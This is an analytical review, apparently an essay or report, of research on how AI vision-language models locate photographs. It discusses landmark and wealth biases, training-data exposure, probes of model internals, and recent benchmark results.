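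A later study, *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), tested newer models on easier pictures. It used 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures, mostly with small numbers of parts to count. People got 98.9% of the normal pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones right. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. In 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number. Sonnet 5 had the highest score on normal pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones. Each question had four options, so random guessing would score 25%.

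Alzahrani and colleagues then looked for the cause. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the name wasn't what prompted the usual answer. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, and so did warning the models that some pictures had unrealistic numbers of parts. In the open models, giving more weight to the relevant image patches raised accuracy by 3.3 points. That change adds no information, so these models must sometimes have had the evidence and failed to use it. The gains are small, though, and leave most of the fault unexplained.

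This is much stronger evidence than LandmarkBias-3K that recognizing something can override what a picture shows, but it doesn't show how often this happens in geolocation. Five-legged dogs are so rare that a model has hardly ever been wrong to answer "four", while copies of famous buildings are real and have captions of their own. Also, seeing the extra leg is enough to answer the question, but a model that doubts that it is seeing the real Eiffel Tower may have to combine several weak clues to place the photo in Hangzhou, where Zhou and colleagues found another copy.

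In the counting tests, models gave the usual number in 64–67% of cases when Alzahrani and colleagues had removed parts from animals, but in only 22–36% when they had added some. Models were thus more likely to overlook a missing part than an extra one. This may matter for places too, because part of the evidence that a replica of the Eiffel Tower isn't in Paris is what the photograph lacks, such as the river and the long park beside the real tower. If models overlook absences in landscapes as they do in animals, they could notice everything in the picture and still fail to see that it can't be Paris.

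## Do signs, building styles and signs of wealth mislead in the same way?

A tower that looks like the Eiffel Tower points to a single location, so a model misled by it usually answers Paris. Cultural cues, such as a script, a roof style or a well-kept street, point to a region or a kind of place, and many countries may share them. These cues rarely settle a location on their own, which fits the answers Zhou and colleagues found for architecture and signs, where the country was right but the city was wrong. When a cultural cue misleads a model, it tends to push the guess towards places where the cue is most common.

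### Text and road signs

Most text in photographs is a cultural cue of this kind. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 5,111 photographs with readable text for *SIGNPOST-Bench* and sorted them by how closely the text was tied to a place. They then used an image editor to remove up to three pieces of text from each photograph and compared the guesses of 20 models. A perfect guess scores 100, and the score halves for about every 139 km of error.

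| Kind of text | Share of pictures | Score with text | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could appear almost anywhere, such as a global brand | 7% | 45.3 | 41.0 |
| Narrows the place to a language or cultural region | 75% | 47.3 | 38.4 |
| Names a place or a unique local business | 18% | 59.7 | 45.4 |

Removing text that only suggested a region lowered scores by 8.9 points, about twice as much as removing text that could appear almost anywhere. For four of the models, replacing the text with other words that suited the region recovered 5.9 of the 8.2 points lost. The text therefore seems to help largely by indicating the right part of the world, and damage from the editing probably wasn't the main cause of the drop. The same study found that text that conflicts with the rest of a scene can redirect a guess, and that such text made every model less accurate on average.

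It is therefore reasonable for a model to look for signs first, but it may be a mistake to look for little else. In its explanations for IMAGEO-Bench, o3 wrote far more about signs and roads than about vegetation, climate or terrain. Li and colleagues suggest that even its colour words were partly about traffic rules, since centre lines are yellow in the United States and often white in Europe. Words such as "German" or "Japanese" were rare. Most of the other nine models also favoured traffic terms, although Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote more about architecture and trees. Expert GeoGuessr players mentioned vegetation nearly as often as infrastructure.

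Part of that contrast may come from the form the models had to fill in. It had a field for text and signage, with street signs and number plates as examples, but no field for plants or climate. Even an answer of "no signs visible" would have added to the count for "signs". Most of the street pictures also came from cities, where even an ideal guesser would often mention signs. The word counts show what o3 wrote about, but a test that changed the vegetation and kept the signs the same would be stronger evidence of which clues it used.

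A few of the sample answers are for pictures with little text. In one, o3 relied on building style instead, citing Mediterranean tiles in a picture from Fort Worth, Texas.

### Building styles

In *AI Sees Your Location—But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a test called FairLocator from 1,200 Street View images of 111 cities in 43 countries. Half the images came from ten cities in each of six countries, and the other half from 60 of the world's most populous cities. The researchers showed each image three times to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 11B and LLaVA 1.6 13B, all since replaced by newer models.

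Some errors look like confusions of style. Models often labelled Australian cities as Los Angeles and Russian ones as Kyiv. Huang and colleagues suggest that Australian and American cities share coastal scenery, sprawl and modern buildings, while Russian and Ukrainian ones share Soviet-era planning and Orthodox churches. GPT-4o, the most accurate model on that half of the test, made far fewer of these mistakes. So the pictures must often have contained enough information to tell the countries apart, but the weaker models failed to detect or interpret it.

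They also tested directly whether a strong cultural cue overrides the rest of a scene, using ten pictures from each of six Chinatowns, in Bangkok, Johannesburg, Lima, London, New York and Sydney. GPT-4o named the right city 88% of the time on average and Gemini 84%, whereas a model that relied on Chinese characters and red lanterns would have answered with a Chinese city. GPT-4o did better in the Chinatowns of Bangkok and Sydney (90% and 100%) than on ordinary street views of those cities (63% and 90%). Its weakest result was 57%, in Johannesburg.

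Chinatowns are an easy test in one respect, because they are well known and often photographed. A model may recognize a particular street, or it may have learned that lanterns beside English signs suggest London or New York. A lone Chinese restaurant in a small Peruvian town would be a harder test. Still, these results count against the idea that a conspicuous cultural cue usually outweighs all the other evidence in an image.

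### Signs of wealth

Huang and colleagues' main finding is that the four models located images from rich cities more accurately than images from poor ones. Of the 60 populous cities, the study classed 20 as developed because those cities were among the 50 with the most millionaires, and the other 40 as developing. Averaged over the models, city accuracy was 48.8% in the developed group and 41.7% in the developing group. The gap in country accuracy was wider, at 71.1% against 57.2%.

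City accuracy was 52.4% for cities of more than 10 million people and 38.5% for the rest, a gap about twice as large as the one for wealth. Large cities tend to have more millionaires, so the developed group may have done better partly because its cities were bigger.

Gemini 1.5 Pro's average error was 399 km for developed cities and 806 km for developing ones. Huang and colleagues label these distances as country-level, which suggests that they measured from one country's reference point to another's and counted a guess in the right country as no error. Gemini named the wrong country for 9.7% of the developed-city pictures and 18.3% of the developing-city ones. If so, its wrong guesses missed by an average of about 4,100 km for developed cities and 4,400 km for developing ones, and the average error was higher for developing cities mainly because Gemini named the wrong country nearly twice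 as often.

A gap in accuracy doesn't show that signs of wealth caused the errors. Huang and colleagues claim that models match modern urban scenes to rich countries and suburban or rural ones to poorer countries, and they rely on individual pictures to support this. GPT-4o mistook urban scenes in Cape Town for San Diego and Nice. Llama mistook a clean, orderly street in Brasília for Sydney, and a high-rise view of Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, for New York. In the other direction, Gemini mistook a rural-looking scene in Moscow for Kharkiv, Ukraine, and one in Madrid for Seville.

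These examples are suggestive at best. Seville is in the same rich country as Madrid. Cape Town, San Diego and Nice are all on the coast and have mild, dry summers, so the climate could have misled GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4o placed modern scenes from poor countries in rich ones, or the reverse.

From their pictures of World Heritage sites, GPT-4o named the right country for all ten sites in each of three regional groups: Latin America, Eastern Europe, and Asia and the Pacific. For the ten African sites, it got the continent right nine times but the country only three times. These errors seem to come more from unfamiliarity with the sites than from a judgement about how rich they look.

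*GeoAgent* is the closest thing to a 2026 retest, and its models included Gemini 3.0 Flash and GPT-5 Mini. Country accuracy was fairly high in both developed and developing regions, but average errors were still much larger in developing ones. Poor photographs don't explain the difference, because Google's images of developing regions were newer and scored slightly higher for quality. The regional gap seen in the four older models therefore persists in newer ones, but *GeoAgent* doesn't establish that visible signs of wealth cause it.

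### Stereotype or sound inference?

An ideal guesser would use signs of wealth too, because new glass towers are more common in some countries than in others. It would therefore sometimes mistake a modern street in Cape Town for one in the United States. We would call a model's use of these signs a stereotype only if it gave the towers more weight than their frequency justifies.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plants and road markings in a picture make South Africa 6 times as likely as the United States, and that such towers are 3 times as common in American street pictures as in South African ones. With a tower in view, an ideal guesser would still consider South Africa twice as likely. A model that treated towers as 30 times as common in the United States would consider the United States 5 times as likely. To tell whether a model gives towers the right weight or too much, researchers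 would have to add or remove the towers and change nothing else, then compare the change in the model's odds with the real difference in frequency.

Counting a model's answers can't replace that comparison, because even a modest and reasonable preference for one city can produce a very lopsided count. GPT-4o answered "Lagos" for 43.7% of its guesses on the Nigerian pictures, although only 10% of them showed Lagos. Suppose a picture contains no clue about which Nigerian city it shows, and a guesser thinks Lagos has a 20% chance and every other city less. The guesser's best single answer is Lagos for every such picture. Because the test allows one answer per picture and includes equal numbers of pictures from large and small cities, Lagos can be guessed far more often than it appears.

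In *GeoBiaset*, Niccoli, Dani and colleagues (2026) did the first half of the comparison, using people and clothing instead of buildings. They took 329 photographs with nobody in the foreground, 47 from each of seven parts of the world, and used an image editor to insert a person. The inserted people varied in gender and across seven categories of apparent race, and half the versions specified clothing associated with the person's racial category. The true location stayed the same.

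Qwen3-VL-8B placed 79.3% of the original pictures within 2,500 km, but only 65.3% of those with a person added. Some of that drop would occur whoever the person was, because anyone standing in the foreground hides part of the scene. Niccoli and colleagues measured this effect for GeoCLIP, a specialist system whose accuracy fell by 26.6 points. They blacked out the person in each edited picture and the same area of the original, and attributed 8.5 points to the hidden scenery, 0.7 to accidental changes in the background, and the remaining 17 or so to the visible person. They report no breakdown for Qwen3-VL, but if hidden scenery lowered its accuracy as much as GeoCLIP's, that would explain more than half of its 14-point drop.

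The clothing results avoid most of this problem, since there is a person in the picture either way. Specifying Southeast Asian clothing, such as a sarong or an ao dai, lowered Qwen3-VL's accuracy within 2,500 km by a further 13.7 points, and clothing associated with Africa lowered it by 8.6. The clothing specified for white people, mostly suits, jeans and dresses, made almost no difference. Even an ideal guesser would be misled more by an ao dai, which is worn mainly in Vietnam, than by jeans, which are worn nearly everywhere. But this doesn't explain why Middle Eastern clothing, such as the abaya, lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, since it is also tied to a region.

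All the systems were more easily misled when the scene had no landmark. GeoCLIP's guess moved from the right region to a wrong one in 26.0% of cases with a landmark and 33.2% of cases without one. Bayes' rule predicts a difference in this direction. A clue that favours the wrong region by 5 to 1 outweighs scenery that favours the right region by 2 to 1, but not scenery that favours it by 50 to 1. The scenery along a plain country road will often favour the right region only weakly, so one person in distinctive clothes or one unusual roof can decide the guess.

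The experiment shows that people's clothes can change a model's estimate of where a photograph was taken, even though clothes reveal little about the land itself. It can't show that the models gave the clothes too much weight without figures for how often people in such clothes appear in photographs from each region.

### Defaulting to the dominant country

When a scene fits several countries, models often choose the largest or best known. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate this by showing Qwen3-VL-4B three pairs of pictures from neighbouring countries and asking for five guesses per picture. Its first guess was India for a stone arch in a dry landscape in Pakistan, and the United States for suburban houses with a fire hydrant in Canada. The correct country was its second guess in both cases.

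Either answer could be reasonable. India has about six times as many people as Pakistan, and the United States about eight times as many as Canada, so the larger neighbour is the better guess when nothing distinguishes the two. The rest of the answers seem less reasonable. For both the Pakistani arch and the Indian temple shown with it, the model listed India, Pakistan, the United States, Australia and Canada, in that order, although Iran or Afghanistan would have been a likelier place than the last three for an old arch in dry country. It also gave identical lists for the Canadian and American suburbs.

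In another pair, a street sign and an American-style lamppost led the model to place a picture from India in the United States, and India wasn't among its five guesses. Population can't explain this error. However, Bharadwaj and colleagues chose these pairs to illustrate confusion, and the model saw both pictures in a pair at once, which may have made its lists of guesses more alike.

Stronger models have made similar mistakes with countryside images. In IMAGEO-Bench, o3 placed a rural scene from Luxembourg in Germany, and Gemini 2.5 Pro placed a Mexican inlet in Florida. Both models based their explanations on vague features, and Li and colleagues quote "grassy embankment" and "sandy shoreline" as examples.

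A model's expectations about which countries are more likely also probably come from its training captions rather than from population figures. Basu and colleagues found that the number of captions naming a country in large training collections has a correlation of 0.82 with the size of its economy. A model that learned from such captions how common each kind of scene is could weigh every clue in a picture correctly and still choose rich countries too often.

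## Does the gap follow what the models have seen?

The exposure explanation is that models locate famous places more easily because their training data holds many more captioned pictures of them. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* found that models generally do better on concepts that are common in their training data. Models' higher scores for rich cities in FairLocator also fit this explanation, although that test compared cities with other cities, not with countryside.

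Photographs with known locations are unevenly spread across the world. Of the 4.2 million such Flickr pictures that Locatelli and colleagues used, 78% came from the G7 countries and the rest of Europe, and 1.6% came from Africa. Their collection of landmark pictures was even more uneven. Outside Europe, most of the pictures came from a few large cities, and the collection hardly covered less populated areas.

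Captions may be less of a problem than pictures. In a sample of 200,000 of the Flickr photographs, about 9% had a caption that named a country. Locatelli and colleagues found these spread fairly evenly over the different kinds of picture, so a photograph of a lake seems about as likely to have one as a photograph of a street. But they didn't count the names of towns and buildings, which identify a location much more precisely and are probably more common in captions of city photographs.

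Exposure can help a model recognize a building, or even a particular photograph, from training. It can also help the model infer the location of a road it has never seen, using what it has learned about a region's roofs or road signs. A model that relied mostly on memory would do much worse in the countryside than at famous landmarks.

### How much location a model's vectors hold

Locatelli and colleagues measured what models had picked up about location without asking them to name any places. They used a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to a model's internal vectors. They fed a picture into a model, took the vector that summarizes the picture at one layer, and estimated the latitude as a weighted sum of its numbers:

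latitude ≈ w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

A second set of weights gives the longitude. The model itself stays as it was. The fitting procedure, ridge regression, looks for weights that keep the squared errors small, with a penalty on large weights so that the probe doesn't latch on to accidents in the sample. The score comes from pictures left out of the fitting:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared differences from the average)

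An R² of 1 means perfect estimates, and 0 means estimates no better than always giving the average coordinates. At 0.75, the typical error is half as large as the typical difference from the average. That still allows large errors: the probe for Google's Gemma 3 12B reached 0.75 on landmarks with a median error of 963 km. So the method tests for a picture's rough location, which is about enough to guess the country.

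A program sorted the Flickr photographs into 40 groups by appearance, with subjects such as streets, lakes, food and soil, and the researchers drew 5,000 from each. They also drew 5,000 pictures from Google Landmarks, each of a different landmark. To stop Paris and New York from dominating, they divided the world into cells along administrative borders and took at most five pictures per cell. This lowered the G7's share of the Flickr sample from 57% to 44%, but about two-thirds of the landmark pictures were still European.

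Models trained on both text and images did better than those trained on images alone. The larger ones averaged an R² above 0.4 across all kinds of picture, while most image-only models averaged below 0.3. The highest scores were 0.80 for streets and 0.75 for landmarks.

These models also learned from different pictures, which could explain part of the difference. Locatelli and colleagues made a stricter comparison between two model families trained on the same web pictures, one with their captions (MetaCLIP) and one without (Web-SSL DINO). At 300 million parameters, the R² on landmarks was 0.70 with captions and 0.26 without, although the captioned model had trained about six times as long. The table compares the largest model of each family on a selection of subjects. The model trained without captions is more than ten times the size of the other.

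| Subject | Images only | Images and captions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streets | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Landmarks | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| Cliffs and mountains | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Nature | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Roads and railways | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Beaches and banks | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Soil | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

Landmarks gained about as much from captions as mountains, roads and even bare soil did. If captions mainly taught models to recognize famous places, landmarks should have gained the most. Captions seem to teach models something about scenery in general, which is some evidence that models can infer a location without recognizing the place. Scenery still scores lower than streets in both columns, so its disadvantage doesn't come from the captions alone.

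The comparison between subjects is limited in two ways. People choose what to photograph, so a mountain on Flickr may well be a famous one. R² also depends on how widely the true locations are spread. The landmark pictures are mostly European, so a probe could make smaller errors on them than on streets and still get a lower R².

The errors by continent only partly fit the exposure explanation. With Gemma 3 12B, the median error on landmarks was 753 km in Europe, 1,866 km in Africa and 3,965 km in South America. Europe has the most pictures and the smallest error, as the explanation predicts. But Africa supplied only 1.1% of the landmark collection and South America 2.5%, so Africa should have had the largest error of the three. The probe may be responsible for this mismatch. It was trained mainly on European pictures, so its uncertain estimates probably drift towards Europe, which is much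 closer to Africa than to South America.

### Does a model use what the probe finds?

A probe shows that a vector contains information about location, but not that the model uses that information when it answers. The probe learns which numbers in the vector matter from thousands of correct coordinates, while the model has to answer with the weights it already has.

The prompt also matters. When Locatelli and colleagues gave Gemma a picture without a question, the R² fell in the later layers, in some cases below zero. When they added a request for the latitude and longitude, it stayed much higher, and for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL on landmarks it rose from about 0.75 to 0.88. A string of random words had no such effect. The request may lead the language model to identify the building and add what it learned from text about the building's location. If so, exposure to both pictures and text helps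 the model locate a famous church, while for a nameless field it has no such text to draw on.

To test more directly whether the model uses the location information in its vectors, the researchers took two pictures of famous places, found the numbers in Qwen2.5-VL-3B's vectors that mattered most to the probe, and copied those numbers from the second picture into the first. If the model relies on these numbers only for location, it should still name the first building but give the second picture's location. This happened with the Step Pyramid of Djoser, which the model still named but placed in Rome instead of Egypt.

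But over 208 pairs, the best setting succeeded only 11% of the time, compared with 6% when the researchers copied the same share of numbers at random. At that setting the stated location changed in 78% of cases, but the building's name usually disappeared as well, so the swap had mostly replaced one picture with the other. The effect also varied between places. Copying the same share of numbers changed the stated location of Cologne Cathedral to Paris but didn't change that of the Eiffel Tower to Cologne. The numbers that the probe relies on probably influence the answer somewhat, but the evidence is thin and covers only famous places.

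### Photographs that were never online

Private photographs can rule out one kind of memory, since a model can't have memorized a picture that nobody published. In *Image-based Geo-localization for Robotics*, Waheed, Ferrarini and colleagues (2025) compared public and private collections. The public collections included Tokyo 24/7, which contains street photographs taken by day, at sunset and at night. The private ones came from routes through towns and countryside around Casoni and Luzzara in Italy. The strongest of their three models was a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which they call GPT-4v. The table shows the share of pictures this model placed within each distance.

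| Pictures | 1 km | 25 km | 75 km | 200 km | 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, day | 65% | 97% | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| Tokyo, night | 70% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Casoni, morning | 0% | 0% | 75% | 98% | 99% |
| Luzzara, morning | 0% | 0% | 44% | 97% | 99% |
| Luzzara, dusk | 0% | 0% | 26% | 71% | 85% |

Waheed and colleagues suspect that the model had seen the public pictures, or others like them, in training. To support this, they show pairs of similar-looking scenes in which the model located the public one to within 1 km but missed the private one.

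But the two kinds of collection differ in more than publication. Tokyo is one of the most photographed cities in the world, and anyone who recognizes it and answers "Tokyo" will usually be within 25 km of the right spot. Its pictures also contain more text. Waheed and colleagues attribute the similar scores by day and night to shop names and street signs that stay legible after dark. The Italian routes have fewer such clues, and since each set follows a single route, its 100 pictures are closer to one test of one area than to 100 separate tests.

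The Italian results are quite good evidence of inference. In the morning pictures, the model nearly always came within 200 km of a minor town, using photographs it can't have seen. It seems to recognize the region and name one of its larger cities. GPT-4.1 placed under 12% of the public OpenStreetView-5M images within even 100 km in the tests by Grainge and colleagues, while the older GPT-4o managed between 31% and 81% on the private Italian sets. The comparison isn't fair, because Italy is well covered by photographers and many countries in OpenStreetView-5M are not. But it suggests that familiarity with the region matters more than whether the particular picture was ever online.

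All ten models tested in IMAGEO-Bench did better on its private photographs than on its public street set. Gemini 2.5 Pro's median error was 0.7 km on the private photographs and 4.2 km on the public ones, and o3's was 0.9 km and 8.2 km. This also suggests that memorized photographs were not the main source of the models' success, since the models should then have done better on the public set.

Li and colleagues collected the private pictures themselves, though, and people tend to take photographs where other people do. From one picture, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized Mackinaw City, Michigan, at night by an aurora and the shape of a bridge. Nobody had published that photograph, but the bridge appears in many others. The set also contains almost no countryside. Gemini labeled 149 pictures urban, 81 suburban, 31 natural and only 8 rural. (The labels add up to 270 pictures, though Li and colleagues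 report a set of 220.) The set can show that models don't need to have seen a photograph to locate it, but not how well they locate unfamiliar countryside.

Anthropic ran a similar check on newer models. It tested its models on 6,000 Flickr photographs from a collection that has long been public, then on pictures from after the models' knowledge cutoff. It reports "a similar distribution of results" but gives no figures and doesn't separate the pictures by type. If that is right, memorized photographs contribute little to the scores. The models could still benefit a lot from having memorized places, because a picture taken last month may show a square that tourists have photographed for decades.

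### The place or the photographer

Exposure can also raise a specialist geolocation system's score without teaching it much about places. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Where or Who?* that 98% of the test images in OpenStreetView-5M came from people who had also contributed training images. One contributor's pictures tend to share a camera, a vehicle and a style of framing, so a system can locate an image largely by matching it to its photographer.

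They split the collection again so that no contributor had images in both the training and test sets, then retrained three systems. For comparison, they also trained each system on a random sample of the original training images, equal in size to the new training set.

| System | Country accuracy, random selection | Country accuracy, no shared photographers |
|---|---|---|
| PLONK, the system built by Dufour and colleagues | 73.2% | 46.6% |
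| Nearest-neighbour search | 69.6% | 42.4% |
| Classifier that picks a map cell | 59.3% | 20.3% |

Removing photographers also removes some of the places they visited, which could lower accuracy by itself. Jiang and colleagues checked this by looking only at test images from map cells that still had training images. Accuracy there fell by nearly as much, between 25 and 36 points.

The nearest-neighbour system copies the location of the most similar training picture. For about half of the test pictures, that match came from the same photographer, and the system named the right country for 93% of them. When Jiang and colleagues made it use the closest match from anyone else, its accuracy on these pictures fell to 48%. For most of them, the training set included other people's pictures taken within 50 km, but the system rarely matched them to those nearby pictures.

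### Teaching a small model the countryside

If rural scenes are hard because training data includes too few of them, training on more of them should help. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried this with InternVL2.5-1B, the smallest of their nine models. They trained it on 12,116 pictures of 20 countries from GeoGuessr-50k and kept another 3,030 for testing. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the model's own weights unchanged.

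Accuracy at identifying the country rose from 40.4% to 79.4%. It rose by 46.0 points for rural scenes and 25.7 for urban ones, so the gap shrank by about 20 points. This narrowing is the most direct evidence for the exposure explanation, and it is why Bharadwaj and colleagues call the rural weakness a data-coverage issue.

Rural scenes gained more partly because they had more room to improve. Bharadwaj and colleagues don't give the starting scores for the two groups, but the three gains imply that about two-thirds of the test pictures were rural. If the gap began at 21 points, as it did for this model on the whole collection, accuracy rose from about 33% to 79% on rural scenes and from about 54% to 80% on urban ones, leaving a gap of about one point. Training would then have removed 69% of the rural errors and 56% of the urban ones. Had it removed the same share of both, rural scenes would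 still have gained 14 points more than urban ones, so the extra room would account for about two-thirds of the 20-point difference in gains. If the gap began at 31 points, the extra room would account for the whole difference.

The model may also have learned which answers the test allowed. Before training, it could name any country in the world, but the answers it saw in training included only 20. Suppose a road could be in any of six countries, three of which are among the 20. A model that learned only this list would improve its chance of guessing correctly from one in six to one in three. The list wouldn't help with a street where a sign already identifies the country. Learning it would therefore help most with ambiguous scenes, and more of those are probably rural.

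Learning how often each country appears would help in the same way. The full collection has roughly 10,000 American pictures, and the other 19 countries must have more than 5,000 combined, so the 15,146 used here are a selection. Bharadwaj and colleagues don't say how they balanced it or what a program would score by always naming the most common country. Letting the untrained model choose from the same 20 countries would have shown how much of the gain came from limiting the possible answers.

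The training and test pictures also all come from the same game, so the model may have learned to use the car and the camera quality as clues, as expert players do. Jiang and colleagues' results show how much a shared source can help, although their systems trained on millions of pictures from Mapillary. Until someone tests the fine-tuned model on photographs from another source, we can't tell how much it learned about countryside and how much about Street View.

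The kinds of mistake that disappeared don't settle the matter either. Mistakes with a lookalike from the guessed country fell from about 10 in every 100 pictures to 8, while those without one fell from 49 to 13. We would expect this if the model had learned what the 20 countries look like, but also if it had merely stopped naming countries outside the list, since a collection of only those 20 countries has no lookalikes from anywhere else.

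Even a real gain in skill might not mean that the model lacked rural data. The training set averaged about 600 pictures per country, far fewer than the millions a model's image encoder learns from. The encoder may already have distinguished these landscapes, and the extra training may mostly have taught the language model to name the country. This seems possible because probes recovered a good deal about location from the vectors of models not trained for the task. HoloGeo's training also raised scores on every kind of test set, not just the kind it was meant for.

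Training the same model on city pictures alone and testing it on countryside would help separate the two explanations. If the rural score rose almost as much as before, the model can't have been short of rural pictures. If the score hardly rose, Bharadwaj and colleagues would have a much stronger case.

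## Do stronger models, longer reasoning and search close the gap?

If the gap exists only because current models are immature, it should narrow as they improve, even without special training on rural pictures. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, but most tests report a single error figure for all kinds of scene. A lower overall error doesn't imply a narrower gap. In a hypothetical test with 60 urban and 40 rural photographs, the overall error could fall even if the model improved only on the urban ones.

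| Model | Right country, urban | Right country, rural | Right country, all | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 75% | 50% | 65% | 25 points |
| New model A | 95% | 60% | 81% | 35 points |
| New model B | 85% | 75% | 81% | 10 points |

Both new models score 16 points more than the old one, but the gap has grown in one and shrunk in the other.

When error is measured in distance, whether the gap closes also depends on whether it is calculated as a difference or a ratio. If a new model's median error falls from 5 km to 1 km in cities and from 500 km to 100 km in the countryside, the difference shrinks from 495 km to 99 km, but the rural error is still 100 times the urban one.

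### Anthropic's 6,000 photographs

In the largest recent test, from September 2026, Anthropic took Flickr photographs with precise location tags, balanced them by continent and removed those that nobody could place, such as vector art and extreme close-ups. The models had no web search or other tools. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the only model in the table whose weights anyone can download.

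| Model | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |

Mythos Preview's median error is about a fifth of Opus 5's, but a change in a small share of the photographs could explain that. If Opus 5 placed 45% of them within 37 km and another 5% between 37 and 181 km, a model that brought only that 5% within 37 km would have a median error of 37 km. Those photographs could show city streets, farmland or both.

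Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 had almost the same median, but Kimi placed 1.7 times as many photographs within 1 km of their true locations. Perhaps it recognized more exact spots without being any better at working out a region from its general appearance. If so, its accuracy gap between famous places and countryside would be wider than Sonnet's.

Separate scores for each kind of scene would settle whether the gap closes, but Anthropic's chart of the results, *YFCC100M Photo Geolocation*, divides them only by distance. Anthropic acknowledges that its tests of finding people mostly resemble searches in large cities, and it leaves precisely locating targets in less populated areas to future research.

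Anthropic concluded that the best models are "approaching superhuman capabilities" at locating outdoor photographs. It had no human scores for these photographs, so it compared the models with GeoGuessr players on Street View, where the top division's median error was 151 km. The players had the advantage of being able to turn and move, but they had a time limit, and the models were given pictures of things that someone had thought worth photographing.

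Removing pictures that nobody could place also lowers the models' median error. If the filter had removed 2,000 of 8,000 photographs, the 3,000 that Mythos Preview placed within 37 km would be half of the filtered set but only 37.5% of the original, so its median error on the full set would be higher. The filter is reasonable, since Street View contains few such pictures. But the result applies to photographs with some evidence of their location, and it doesn't show that a model would beat an expert on the same picture.

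### Photographs that nobody had published

The investigative group Bellingcat has tested models three times on its staff's own photographs. Its *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* says the first round, in June 2025, used 25 holiday photographs from every continent, ranging from cities to remote countryside. Staff scored each answer from 0 to 10, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best. The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025) notes that a few ChatGPT models narrowly beat Google Lens, a reverse image search, while the other models did worse. An unsigned summary, *Saturday OSINT Special!*, adds that models still struggled with rural settings, but it gives no figures.

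Two months later, Bellingcat repeated the test with 24 models and 20 of the photographs. Google's AI Mode came first, and the new GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high. o4-mini-high had identified a city street with skyscrapers behind it, but GPT-5 in "Thinking" mode placed it in the wrong country. A newer model can be worse even at urban scenes, just as a larger Qwen model can be worse than smaller ones.

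One picture from that round resembles the cases that Zhou and colleagues blame on landmark bias. It showed a beach hotel in Noordwijk, the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel beyond the dunes. Most of the older models recognized the country, but many chose Scheveningen, whose Ferris wheel stands on a pier. They seem to have given the wheel more weight than the dunes around it. Scheveningen is less than 20 km from Noordwijk, so the error was small compared with the errors of thousands of kilometres that occur with rural scenes. GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro did worse, choosing a beach in France, and only AI Mode named Noordwijk.

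Bellingcat ran its third round in response to Anthropic's claim. Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, gave each model 52 unpublished photographs, many harder than in earlier rounds, and asked for one pair of coordinates for each. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. The leading models placed over half the photographs within 25 km, and several placed at least ten (19%) within 1 km. These shares are close to those Anthropic reported, but with 52 photographs the margin of error on a 50% share is about 14 percentage points either way.

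No model came close to perfection at finding the exact spot, which matters most to investigators. The GeoGuessr score hardly changes when an already small error shrinks, so Postma and Ramalho added a logarithmic score from 0 to 100. Cutting an error from 5 km to 500 metres raises this score as much as cutting it from 500 km to 50 km. They conclude that models have improved markedly, but the size of the improvement is hard to state because both the photographs and the scoring changed between rounds.

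The fast version of GeoSeer, a commercial geolocation service, rejected four of the 52 photographs as unsuitable, and a Mistral model rejected one for lack of information. These refusals suggest, but don't prove, that some scenes have too few features for a model to locate them. A model can also guess, so an answer doesn't prove that a photograph is informative.

In November 2026, the Shanghai news outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻) ran a smaller test with ten photographs from colleagues' phones, each from a different country (*明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？*, 2026). It tried four chatbots and two specialist tools once each. ChatGPT, running GPT-6, had a median error of 390 metres and placed six photographs within 1 km. Gemini and DeepSeek each placed half of the photographs within 25 km, but their median errors were 259 km and 420 km respectively.

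Yet ChatGPT scored fewer GeoGuessr points in total than GeoSeer and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. Both were less precise than ChatGPT on most pictures but more consistent across different kinds. Three of ChatGPT's ten guesses missed by more than 25 km. Small errors lose few points, so at least one of those misses was probably large.

Before the test, The Paper's fact-checkers rated how hard each photograph looked. They judged the easiest to be a street beside the Hall of Justice in Los Angeles, with a landmark and a bus-stop sign in view, and the hardest to be a roadside near Lake Turkana in Kenya. The Los Angeles street came only seventh of ten in the combined scores, mainly because Gemini placed it in Japan. The best-scoring photograph was of a place in Spain and had been rated moderately difficult; all six tools placed it within 1 km of the correct location. With so few guesses, one absurd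 answer can change the order, but a leading company's chatbot still failed on a scene that a person would consider easy.

### Plain scenes without a landmark

Models could already place some very plain scenes in 2025. In *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes giving OpenAI's o3 increasingly unhelpful pictures. All but the first were old photographs of his that weren't online. He took screenshots to remove the location data and flipped each picture left to right to make it harder to match with Street View.

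| Picture | o3's best guess | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, featureless plain in New Mexico | Llano Estacado, Texas and New Mexico | Right region; the exact point was about 180 km off |
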